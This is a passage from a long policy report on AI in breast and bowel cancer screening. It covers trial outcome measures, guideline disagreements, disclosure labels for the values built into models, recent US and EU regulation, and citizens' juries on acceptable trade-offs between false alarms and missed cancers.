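Of these, only MASAI's main measure concerns cancers that screening missed. The others' results improve when more cancer of any kind is found, including overdiagnosed cancer. The EDITH researchers will also report the size, type and grade of cancers, and will count interval cancers in a later analysis. They do not list deaths as an outcome.

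The choice of measure also affects which benefits count. A system that found the same cancers with half the reading would have succeeded in MASAI but would miss EDITH's target for detection. Yet Zhang reports that the NHS will change its practice if AI is as safe and effective as current screening, which is a lower standard. If AI saves a lot of work but finds only 0.5 more cancers per 1,000, the trial could miss its target and the NHS could still reasonably adopt the software. The researchers consulted patient and public representatives about the limit on recalls, and could usefully have asked them about this trade-off too.

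### Three guidelines on polyp detection

Guideline panels have already had to judge a cancer tool without data on deaths. The tool is AI software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. Researchers usually judge it by the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that this share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another of 1,058. In the first trial, most of the gain came from adenomas smaller than 10 mm, few of which would ever become cancer. Neither trial measured how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

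In 2025 three panels reviewed largely the same evidence and came to three different conclusions:

- A panel convened by the *BMJ* suggested that doctors should not use the software routinely.
- The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it.
- The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy suggested using it.

The panels agreed that the software finds more polyps, but they had to rely on computer models to estimate its effect on cancer. They estimated roughly one fewer bowel cancer per 1,000 people over ten years, though this benefit is very uncertain. Extra procedures are close to certain, because doctors bring patients back sooner after finding adenomas. The panels estimated from the models that dozens more people per 1,000 would need more frequent colonoscopies.

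Suppose the software leads to 60 extra check-ups for each cancer it prevents. Someone who would accept 100 check-ups to prevent a cancer should favour the software, and someone who would accept only 30 should oppose it, even if they agree on every number. Such differences probably explain most of the gap between the *BMJ* and European panels. A society of specialists may see a missed polyp as a failure, while a patient may care more about another day of laxatives and sedation.

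Panels disagree partly about the evidence, because they also have to decide how far to trust a model that estimates future cancers from small polyps. More data would narrow that disagreement. Until then, whether a panel acts on the model or refuses to, it is weighing the harm of adopting a useless tool against the harm of delaying a useful one. The American panel leaves that judgement to each doctor and patient, which is honest but doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy the software.

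The disagreement is also milder than it sounds. The *BMJ* and European recommendations were both weak, meaning the panels expected many well-informed patients to choose differently.

### How long to wait

The current trials are unlikely to show clearly whether AI reduces deaths. According to figures that Zhang cites from Cambridge, Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year and prevents about 1,300 deaths, or one for every 1,600 women. If AI made screening 10% more effective, it would prevent one more death for every 16,000 women. The EDITH trial has about 220,000 women in each group, so the difference would be about 14 deaths. If each group had 500 deaths from breast cancer during follow-up, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 30. Requiring proof of fewer deaths would therefore take a far larger trial and, in practice, mean never adopting the software.

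Even the shorter trials take years. The British government announced EDITH in February 2025 (Department of Health and Social Care, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, 2025), but recruitment did not begin for another 21 months. The trial is due to run until November 2028, and interval cancers take three more years to appear, so the interval-cancer result can't arrive before the end of 2031.

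By then the companies will have replaced the software. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* has already compared it with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the update made almost no difference for the cancers radiologists had missed. A service can't assume that a trial result for one version holds for the next, but if it required a new trial for every update, it would always be using old software.

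The shortage of radiologists increases the harm from delaying adoption. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe growing numbers of mammograms and too few people to read them. Among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming a reading speed of 50 mammograms an hour. The same rate of saving across Britain's programme would free about 20 full-time radiologists. In November 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed EDITH but warned that the software would not meet the immediate need for more staff.

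Waiting may also lead to deaths. If MASAI's increase in detection held in Britain, each year of delay would mean nearly 3,000 cancers found later or not at all. Some of the women affected would lose a chance of a cure, and others would avoid treatment they didn't need. Without knowing how many women are in each group, nobody can say whether the delay does more harm than good.

These are strong arguments against waiting for data on deaths, but they don't justify introducing AI everywhere at once. A service can adopt it in stages, starting with uses that have evidence from randomised trials and keeping a human reader for every mammogram. Each new version would first have to pass a test on stored images. The MASAI researchers are keeping their mammograms so they can compare an updated program's scores with what happened to the women. This test is quick, but it can't show how radiologists will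 react to the new scores, so the service would also need to monitor recalls, interval cancers and the grade of in situ cancers after the update.

If a health service draws lots to decide which sites get the software first, the sites still waiting provide a fair comparison at little extra cost. When enthusiastic hospitals go first instead, any later difference may be due to the hospitals rather than the software. The comparison should last at least two screening rounds, because a shorter one would end before anyone could see whether the other sites were catching up.

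A staged introduction can also become permanent by default. Hospitals may stop training or hiring second readers, and then they can't go back. Doctors' skills may also fade. Sánchez reports a before-and-after study of doctors who had used AI routinely in colonoscopy. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% when they later worked without it. This is only one study, and other things may have changed in the meantime, but it gives services a reason to keep some clinics reading without AI.

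Monitoring protects patients only if someone is required to act on the results. Before the first site starts using the model, the service should state which results would make it stop using it, such as 10% more interval cancers, or twice as many low-grade in situ cancers with no fall in advanced disease. Managers who set these limits later will already have paid for the software and reorganised their staff around it, so they may be reluctant to choose limits that could end its use.

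## What developers should disclose about built-in values

A screening service can set sensible limits for a model only if it knows which values the developers built into it. Many people call for "transparent" medical AI for this reason, but they use the word to mean three different things: an explanation of how a model reached a particular output, documentation of how developers built and tested the model, or a statement of trade-offs that sets out which harms the model's users accept to avoid others, and who decided that.

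### Explanation, documentation and trade-offs

A mammography model can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose company A's software draws a box around the spot that triggered each alarm. A radiologist can see where to look, but the company has published nothing about its training images or how many false alarms it considered acceptable. Company B publishes 60 pages on its images, scanners, labels and test results, but its software returns only a score. The company reports a threshold of 0.80 without explaining why it chose that number.

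Company C publishes only one sentence about its software, in which it explains that the software recalls a woman when her estimated risk of cancer reaches 2%, that this means accepting up to 49 false alarms to find one more cancer, and that the screening service's board chose the 2% threshold. Nobody outside the company knows what it trained the software on or why the software flags a particular woman.

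Company C has disclosed the value judgement that matters most to the women it screens, but nobody can check it without test results. If women who score 2% really have a 1% risk, the service is accepting 99 false alarms for each cancer found, not 49. A statement of trade-offs therefore needs supporting documentation, such as test results, but not an explanation of each output.

### Should health services bar AI that nobody can explain?

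Carter and colleagues want suppliers to show which values they encoded, which means stating trade-offs. They link this demand to their suggested ban on AI that nobody can explain, because they think people who can see how an algorithm works can also see what values it encodes. Their other main reason for a ban is that it seems unfair to hold doctors responsible for advice they can't explain. Doctors explain their own decisions imperfectly, but the law and their profession can require them to try.

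The pneumonia models from the 1990s are probably the best evidence for this view, because they show that readable rules can reveal mistakes nobody was looking for. Researchers noticed the dangerous rule about asthma because they could read one program's rules. A neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone seeing it. The researchers could have tested the network by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's file and comparing the predictions, but they would first have had to suspect a problem with asthma.

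Even so, banning opaque models seems a poor way to find out about values. Anyone can follow the kidney equation step by step, but the formula doesn't show why its developers thought a 30% margin of error was good enough. And even an opaque mammography model has a threshold that anyone can question, because it is just a number.

Doctors can also take responsibility for using a tool they can't explain if trials show that it works. *Presenting artificial intelligence, deep learning, and machine learning studies to clinicians* points out that other medical technologies, and even many human analyses, are black boxes. A radiologist may be unable to say exactly why one shadow looks worse than another. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with an opaque program than without it. If some of those extra cancers were dangerous, a ban on opaque programs would have harmed the women who had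 them.

A ban would also encourage companies to supply explanations that only look convincing. A common kind is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model most. In 2018 the computer scientist Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced models' learned numbers with random ones and found that some heat-map methods still produced much the same picture. A company could use one of these methods to satisfy a carelessly written ban.

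A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Health services could require developers to state the trade-offs in every model, but to explain a model's output only where nobody can easily check it against what happened, as with much treatment advice.

### The "Values In the Model" label

In *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues propose a standard label for disclosing a model's built-in values. The proposal came out of a project on responsible AI in healthcare, and the journal co-hosted the project's September 2025 conference in Maine, according to the HMS Center for Bioethics. Basu compares the label to the nutrition labels on food.

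Goldberg and colleagues give the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that is paid for each procedure recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious conditions. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and trying physical therapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation, so a patient who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that money had influenced it. The researchers doubt that training on more hospital records would help, because the records reflect the same incentives.

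One proposal is to test systems on cases that bring values into conflict. In one case, a young woman is in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses supplements and isn't eating more, but her weight is stable, and the doctors must decide whether to insert a feeding tube against her will. Of the clinicians asked, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Fourteen language models also split. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) had already used a simpler version of the method, in which a model chooses between two patients who both need care.

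The label would combine two kinds of information:

- **Test results.** Clinicians, patients, managers, insurers, ethicists and others would help to build a large library of cases, and their answers would show how each group resolves them. A system would then answer the same cases. It might match most insurers and differ from most patients.
- **Developers' statements.** Developers would disclose what they did on purpose, such as training a system to recommend more procedures or instructing it to act for a hospital that is paid per procedure.

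A hospital could then see whether a system leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment, and whether it tends to put autonomy ahead of preventing harm. The label would also separate judgements about money and shared resources from judgements about what is best for one patient. Goldberg and colleagues want to replace the test cases regularly to keep the label current, since any widely used set will probably end up in developers' training data. They also want hospitals to log what systems do in real use, along with the clinical context.

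Testing a system is better than asking it about its values, because a language model's choices can conflict with its stated values, as Chandak and colleagues note. The label should show how each group split on the cases as well as how often the system sided with the group's majority, because the second figure alone could mislead. If clinicians split 53 to 47 on every case, a system that always sided with the majority would score 100%, although a randomly chosen clinician would agree with it only 53% of the time.

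The library would also have to be large. A system that matched most patients in 35 of 50 cases would score 70%, but its rate on a wider set of similar cases could plausibly be between 56% and 81%. Each branch of medicine may need its own set. Basu found that GPT-5.2's advice scored 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in a heart case and 3 in a cancer case, and concluded that labels should cover each field separately. With only one case per field, the difference may come from the cases rather than the fields, but a single overall score could hide differences between fields. Someone would also have to maintain the library, and Basu reports that the project's members found no existing organisation with the necessary mix of expertise.

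### A draft label for a mammography model

The main trade-off in mammography software can be expressed as a number, so the software's label could be more exact than a language model's. The product below is invented, and its results are those of setting A in the earlier example of 10,000 women.

| Item | Entry | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Any breast cancer, including DCIS, within 39 months | Developer |
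| Source of labels | One pathologist's report per biopsy; women with no cancer recorded in 39 months count as healthy | Developer |
| Overdiagnosis | Not measured; overdiagnosed cancers count as correct detections | Nobody |
| Threshold | Recall at an estimated risk of 2% | Screening service's board, from three settings offered |
| Exchange rate | Up to 49 false alarms accepted to find one more cancer | Follows from the threshold; board approved it |
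| Results per 10,000 women | 48 cancers found, 12 missed, 398 false alarms | Not a choice |
| Groups tested | Age, breast density, ethnicity, make of scanner; too few cancers to judge results for two ethnic groups | Developer |
| Women excluded | Those with breast implants | Developer |
| Version | 3.1; label lapses when the software changes | Screening service |

The entry "nobody" helps the service see where a default has replaced a decision. The label gives both the exchange rate at the threshold and the overall results, because the overall results alone would make the threshold look stricter than it is.

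Two long papers, by Kelly and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues, already contain much of this information for Google's system. But their rule for setting thresholds doesn't give an exchange rate, so a manager would have to read both papers and calculate the rate themselves.

If a bowel scan's label gave a rate of 15 false alarms for each extra polyp found, a hospital could also compare that rate with the median rates that patients (22) and professionals (6) would accept in the study by Boone and colleagues. It would then know that the rate is acceptable to the typical patient but not to the typical professional.

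### What the rules require in December 2026

The United States is about to drop its most detailed disclosure rule for predictive software. Since January 2025, companies with certified health record systems have had to give users 31 facts about predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The companies have also had to disclose publicly how they manage the tools' risks, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

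ONC, the federal office in charge, finalised the repeal of both duties in October 2026, effective 28 December. It had proposed abolishing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and eventually abolished 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still removed the 31 facts. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the package as a way to reduce burdens on developers and support innovation.

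This has a limited effect on mammography. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the duty covered tools supplied as part of certified health record systems, so it would usually have missed image-reading software that a hospital bought separately. The duty also concerned documentation, and a company could supply all 31 facts without stating how many false alarms it considered as bad as one missed case.

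The FDA regulates software that reads mammograms as a medical device. For programs that detect and diagnose cancer on images, it requires labelling that covers the intended patients, known limitations and test results. In draft guidance from January 2025, it suggested that companies could add a short model card. None of this requires a company to disclose how many false alarms it considers acceptable to detect one more cancer.

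Much of the software that gives treatment advice never goes through FDA review. American law exempts some programs that don't analyse images if doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on which programs qualify. The exemption gives developers a reason to explain recommendations but doesn't require them to disclose trade-offs. The repeal removes one of the few federal disclosure duties that applied to these programs.

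The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing values. It treats most diagnostic AI as high-risk, and developers will have to record their main design choices, the reasons for them and what they designed the system to optimise. They must keep this record for regulators and certifying bodies but need not publish it. Hospitals will get instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. These duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct requirements.

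The most relevant questions appear in voluntary checklists for researchers. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, asks why the researchers chose the predicted outcome, who assessed it if that required interpretation, and how they set any thresholds. STARD-AI, a 2025 checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, also asks for the reasons behind cut-offs. Researchers can answer "we maximised Youden's index" without stating the exchange rate this implies between missed cases and false alarms. Adding a line to each checklist that asks for this rate would fix the omission. The checklists also apply to published studies, so a company that sells an updated model without publishing a study has no checklist to complete.

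### Objections to value labels

Developers may not know what values they built in. A programmer who balances two classes of images may never have thought about false alarms, and nobody at a language model company can list the priorities of every person who rated its answers. But developers can report what they did, and outsiders can then use the threshold and the test results to work out the exchange rate between false alarms and missed cancers. For a language model, developers would have to rely mostly on tests.

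Those tests may not predict what a system does in a clinic. A hospital's hidden instructions can change a language model's advice, and human arbitrators overrule many of a mammography model's alarms. Records of actual use help show what systems do in practice. Medicare, America's public insurance programme for older people, is trying out AI that helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports records from Texas in which the AI approved 62% of requests, while 84% were approved after clinicians had reviewed them. The clinicians thus approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This 58% may not be an error rate, because a program designed to approve only clear cases would produce similar figures. A hospital would still want to know the figure, especially since the companies involved earn part of their income from savings on denied requests. The figures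 became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records.

ONC based its case for repeal largely on its finding that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* says the office also cited a lack of proven clinical usefulness. A large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some commenters pointed out that the main readers are the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. That reply is convincing, because a doctor on a night shift has no time to study a threshold, and the hospital has already chosen it by then.

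Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital chain could insist on this and add the exchange rate to the list. A small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the seller offers, so there is good reason to keep a legal minimum.

The most serious objection is that disclosing a value doesn't justify it. An insurer could state openly that its adviser favours cheaper care, and the advice could still be bad for patients. Disclosure can even make things worse. In experiments published in 2005, the psychologist Daylian Cain and colleagues found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and that their clients didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure could also give a company an excuse to blame the hospital that bought its software, or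 the patient who used it.

Patients also can't always act on what they read. Labels can help someone choose between two health apps, but a woman in a national screening programme can't have her mammogram read at a different threshold because she dislikes the one on the label. She can still object to the threshold, and the last column of the draft label would show who chose it.

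## Public deliberation about AI in cancer care

A screening service can't give every woman her own rules. There are too few appointments to let each woman set her own recall threshold, and staffing and cost also limit her choice between human and AI readers. Suppose a service screens 100,000 mammograms a year and each reader gets through 50 an hour. Using two human readers takes 4,000 hours, and replacing one of them with AI saves 2,000. If a tenth of the women insisted on two human readers, the service would need only 200 of those hours back, but if half insisted, it would need 1,000. Each woman's choice therefore depends on a collective decision, because the service has to decide years ahead how many readers to train, and money it spends on them can't pay for anything else.

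### The case for giving people a say

The argument that the people affected should help to make such decisions runs roughly as follows:

1. A screening programme needs one set of rules on recall, staffing and cost, and these rules apply to everyone who takes part.
2. Any set of rules leaves some people worse off so that others can benefit.
3. Evidence can show how many people gain and lose, but not how to weigh their interests.
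4. Well-informed people weigh those interests differently, and knowing the evidence best doesn't make an expert's weighting right for everybody.
5. People are entitled to a say in rules that expose them to harm for the benefit of others.
6. The people affected by a screening programme should therefore have a say in its rules.

Existing guidelines support the third and fourth premises. *Mammography screening*, a Danish study of informed citizens, notes that major medical organisations disagree about whether to offer screening at all, at which ages, and how often, partly because their experts make different value judgements.

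The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute. Voters already have a say because they elect the government that runs the programme, but hardly anyone votes based on a recall threshold. Some political theorists also doubt that the public understands complex policy well enough to help make it. In *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) give the standard reply that ordinary people can reach sound judgements with enough time and good information.

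The argument doesn't establish who counts as affected. That group could include taxpayers, who pay for screening, and patients with symptoms, who may be waiting for the same radiologists. The argument also supports giving affected people only a say, not the final decision.

### Conditions for a fair process

In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how American health insurers could legitimately refuse to pay for some treatments when people disagree about what is fair. They proposed four conditions, which they called "accountability for reasonableness":

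- **Publicity.** The decision-maker publishes the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Relevance.** Fair-minded people would accept that the reasons bear on the question, even if they disagree with the result.
- **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

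A service that recalled women at a 2% risk would have to publish that figure and defend it. Under the relevance condition, "the software came with this setting" would not be an acceptable reason, but "we would accept 49 false alarms to find one more cancer" would be. However, a committee of experts could meet all four conditions without consulting any patients, so the conditions don't show who should decide.

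### Developers, clinicians, health authorities or the public

Developers know their model best and have to make some choices, such as how to label a doubtful biopsy, long before anyone else sees the model, but they also want to sell it. When Carter and colleagues searched for breast screening start-ups in August 2019, they found some that sold to health systems and others that offered AI with new, unproven tests. The latter were more likely to market directly to consumers, often with pictures of women below the recommended screening age. Cancer is rarer at those ages, so a larger share of alarms will be false.

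Clinicians see what both kinds of mistake do to patients, and they are responsible for the care that follows. But their own risks are lopsided, because a radiologist may face a lawsuit over a missed cancer and hardly ever faces one over an overdiagnosed cancer. Software that replaces readers also threatens some radiologists' work, which gives them a reason to find fault with it.

Health authorities have the legal power to decide and can compare spending on screening with other uses of the money. But they also have to keep the programme running, so an authority short of radiologists may be too quick to accept software that saves labour.

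Members of the public bear the harms and pay the bills, and most have no product or career to protect. However, most start with little knowledge. In the British survey, for example, most people had never heard of overdiagnosis. A majority might also accept harms that fall mainly on a minority, such as extra false alarms for women with dense breasts.

No group should decide alone how AI is used in cancer care. A sensible division would be for developers and clinicians to estimate what each option would do, a group of citizens to judge which trade-offs are acceptable, and the health authority to make the decision and answer for it. The citizens would need to be able to question the experts, because the estimates also contain value judgements, such as what counts as cancer.

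### Surveys, consultations and citizens' juries

In a survey, many people answer the same questions, usually without being taught about the subject first. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, for example, used 1,950 responses from an Australian web panel and, for some questions, 2,498 more from a second survey. A good survey shows how common an opinion is, but people may have formed that opinion while answering.

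A consultation invites anyone to comment. It is a good way to find objections that officials have missed. But companies, professional bodies and campaigners are the most likely to reply, so counting replies is a poor way to measure public opinion.

A citizens' jury is a small group, typically 25 to 35 people, selected at random to resemble the population. The jurors study an issue, hear from experts and question them, and write recommendations with reasons. Their recommendations suggest what the public might think if it had time to learn about the subject, but they are a poor guide to exact percentages. If 18 of 30 jurors favoured an option, support in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, even if the jurors were a perfectly random sample.

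A Dutch survey on AI in mammography shows why it can be worth going beyond a questionnaire. Yfke Ongena and colleagues (2021) surveyed 922 women aged 16 to 75, and about 78% thought a human check was necessary. About 38% favoured AI as the second reader, and nearly as many neither agreed nor disagreed. Many of the women in this undecided group might have formed a view if they had learned more.

### What discussion groups and juries have concluded

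*Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* (Carter, Carolan and colleagues, 2023) reports on eight online discussion groups held in mid-2021. The 50 women, aged 50 to 74, watched an introduction, talked for about two hours and voted on what women would care about most and least. Thirty-five chose accuracy as one of the things women would care about most. For the things women would care about least, 39 chose value for money and 29 chose being told how the AI works.

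All eight groups wanted human experts to stay central. Women wanted AI to perform better than the current system before BreastScreen, the national programme, introduced it. Some wanted it tested alongside normal screening for 5, 10 or 20 years.

These were discussion groups, not a jury. Among the women, 54% had degrees, compared with 24% of Australian women their age. Some wrongly thought that AI would replace the staff who take the X-rays. The main limitation for setting a threshold is that the statement about accuracy described "fewer false alarms or missed cancers", so the women never had to choose between the two.

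Australia's national citizens' jury met in March and April 2023 to consider when, if ever, health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The organisers wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households and selected 30 jurors from 109 eligible volunteers (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024, *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*). The jurors spent 15 days learning and talking online, and 28 of them then met in Sydney for three days. A recommendation needed 24 votes to pass.

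The jury made 15 recommendations, including a national charter with an independent board, compulsory reporting of bad outcomes, and guidelines on patients' rights. Thirteen were unanimous, including one to approve an AI system only if it performs at least as well as current practice. This is a lower bar than the women in the discussion groups had wanted, and it doesn't settle hard cases, such as a model that finds more cancers than current practice but also raises more false alarms. Such general wording may be one reason the jurors agreed so easily.

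Two British juries considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry each spent five days on the question in February 2019. They chose between three imaginary systems: one that was less accurate than human experts but explained its decisions fully, one that was as accurate as experts and explained them partially, and one that was more accurate than experts but gave no explanation.

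| Decision | Full explanation | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors reasoned that an accurate diagnosis could save a life, whereas a rejected job applicant could learn from an explanation. Their votes count against banning medical AI that nobody can explain, at least where explanations actually reduce accuracy. The evidence for a contrast between medicine and other fields is weaker because the cases had different kinds of witnesses. Those in the medical cases included a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker, but those in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, rather than people the systems would judge.

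Doctors may see the question differently. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though they did not have to choose between explainability and accuracy.

A jury of 24 people met in Ireland from September to December 2024 (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). The jury made 25 recommendations on healthcare AI. According to RTÉ, the jurors called for an independent regulator and wrote an open letter to two ministers. Like the Australian jury, they focused on how to govern AI in general.

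### Human control in principle and in Danish screening

Many people want doctors to keep control. In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues found that Australians in another set of discussion groups did not support AI that takes decisions away from health professionals. Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, break this principle into three conditions: AI should respect the autonomy of patients and doctors, humans should be able to oversee it, and it should never have the final say.

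They then compare the principle with breast screening in Denmark, where two readers assess each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict. In the Capital Region, software gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100 and replaces the first human reader when the score is 42 or lower. The second reader can't see the software's assessment, so can't question or overrule it. If the two disagree, the case goes to a consensus conference. Jensen and Bjerring argue that this gives the software the same standing as a radiologist and strains all three conditions, yet the Danish health system treats the arrangement as good care.

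They offer two explanations. Denmark has too few radiologists, and waiting for a possible cancer diagnosis is frightening, so a faster answer is a kind of care. They contrast this with preventing sudden cardiac death, where patients want a doctor to take responsibility for difficult treatment decisions. A Danish screening visit takes about five minutes and includes no consultation, so AI removes little human contact.

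The case shows convincingly that the right amount of human control depends on the setting. But Jensen and Bjerring relied on policy documents and press reports, which show what health authorities endorse, not what radiologists or patients think. Staff shortages can also lead people to accept an arrangement they would otherwise reject. It may be that the principle is also more intact than Jensen and Bjerring suggest, because a human still reads every mammogram and humans settle every disagreement, so the software can neither recall a woman nor clear her by itself.

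### Objections to citizens' juries

Juries are small, and few people agree to take part. Only 1.8% of the households invited to the Australian jury produced an eligible volunteer, so the jurors were probably more interested in the subject than most people. Two juries can also reach different verdicts from the same evidence. When the British jurors considered job applications, 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle system, while those in Manchester split evenly among all three. The votes on the medical cases were similar in both cities, which makes them more credible. It is therefore sensible to hold two or three juries on the same question.

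Organisers also influence the result by choosing the question, the witnesses and the background reading. The four experts who briefed the Australian jury also co-wrote the paper about it. One of them and the lead facilitator had co-written the 2020 paper that urged caution about AI in breast cancer care. The experts reviewed one another's presentations, and nothing suggests that anyone steered the jurors, but a sceptic could reasonably ask for more independent experts and facilitators.

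Frost and colleagues evaluated that jury and found evidence that it met 67 of 77 criteria. It fell short partly because the organisers had not told jurors who chose the evidence, and the people who chose it had not publicly declared any conflicts of interest. Nearly a third of the jurors felt they had too little time. Three of the four evaluators had helped to run the jury, so an outside team might have been harsher. The British organisers had an independent panel check their materials for bias, which seems worth copying.

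Briefings also go out of date. The Australian women met when the MASAI trial had only just begun, and some of the real-world testing they asked for has since taken place. A jury's opinion on whether AI is ready may stay relevant for only a year or two, but its opinion on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a missed cancer should stay relevant longer, because it doesn't depend on the version of the software.

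The most serious weakness is that nobody has to follow a jury's recommendations. Few policymakers took part in planning the Australian jury. Its recommendations informed a national policy roadmap, according to the University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?* The British juries' findings informed official guidance on explaining AI decisions. But an editorial published with the Australian results, *Artificial intelligence in health care*, warned that the value of the recommendations would depend on timely implementation.

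None of these exercises is known to have changed a model's design, a recall threshold or a purchase. The nearest case concerns patients' data. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* describes a two-day jury in May 2022 that included people with cancer and carers. The jurors decided that a study called RAPID-RT should use anonymised patient records under an "informed opt-out", in which patients learn how their data are used and can refuse. Their decision concerned a real project, but it did not involve weighing one kind of medical error against another.

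### A question a jury could answer

A screening service would learn more by asking the narrower question of how many extra false alarms, and how much possible overdiagnosis, are acceptable for one fewer interval cancer. Some recent exercises have come closer to this. Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025) taught 40 Australian women about four ways of using AI in a screening programme and studied how they chose between them (*How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*). *Societal views on using risk-based innovations to inform cancer screening* describes three British juries in 2023 that considered whether people at higher risk of cancer should get priority for screening and tests. The organisers asked jurors to think about society as a whole and not just themselves, which is also the right perspective for setting a shared threshold.

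The jurors could compare different settings of one model, as in this invented example for 100,000 women. Each row shows what changes when the service moves to a more sensitive setting.

| Change | Interval cancers avoided | Extra false alarms | Extra women overdiagnosed | For each interval cancer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice to setting 1 | 10 | 500 | 2 to 10 | 50 false alarms, 0.2 to 1 overdiagnosed |
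| Setting 1 to setting 2 | 10 | 2,000 | 5 to 20 | 200 false alarms, 0.5 to 2 overdiagnosed |
| Setting 2 to setting 3 | 5 | 2,500 | 5 to 15 | 500 false alarms, 1 to 3 overdiagnosed |

Jurors should judge false alarms and overdiagnosis together, because someone who would accept either 200 false alarms or two overdiagnosed women to avoid one interval cancer might not accept both. Jurors might approve the first change, approve the second only if it overdiagnosed no more than one woman for each interval cancer avoided, and reject the third. The service could then adopt setting 1 and wait for better estimates of overdiagnosis before considering setting 2.

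To turn the answer into a threshold, analysts would need to know what share of the extra cancers found would otherwise have become interval cancers. If the share were a quarter, 200 false alarms per interval cancer avoided would equal 50 per extra cancer found, which implies a threshold of about 2%.

The briefing would have to explain that avoiding an interval cancer doesn't always save a life. It should also tell the jurors how uncertain the figures are, since even a trial as large as MASAI did not settle how much overdiagnosis there was.

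Choosing witnesses would be difficult. A woman whose cancer the service missed and a woman who had a false alarm can each tell the jury what happened to them. But no one can speak as an overdiagnosed patient, because patients can't know that they were overdiagnosed, and many of them probably believe that screening saved their lives. The organisers would have to make up for this, perhaps by asking a woman treated for low-risk DCIS to describe her treatment and explain that she will never know whether she needed it.

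Before the jury meets, the health authority should promise either to adopt the jury's answer or to publish its reasons for doing something else. It should also say what new evidence, such as a reliable estimate of overdiagnosis, would lead it to ask the question again.
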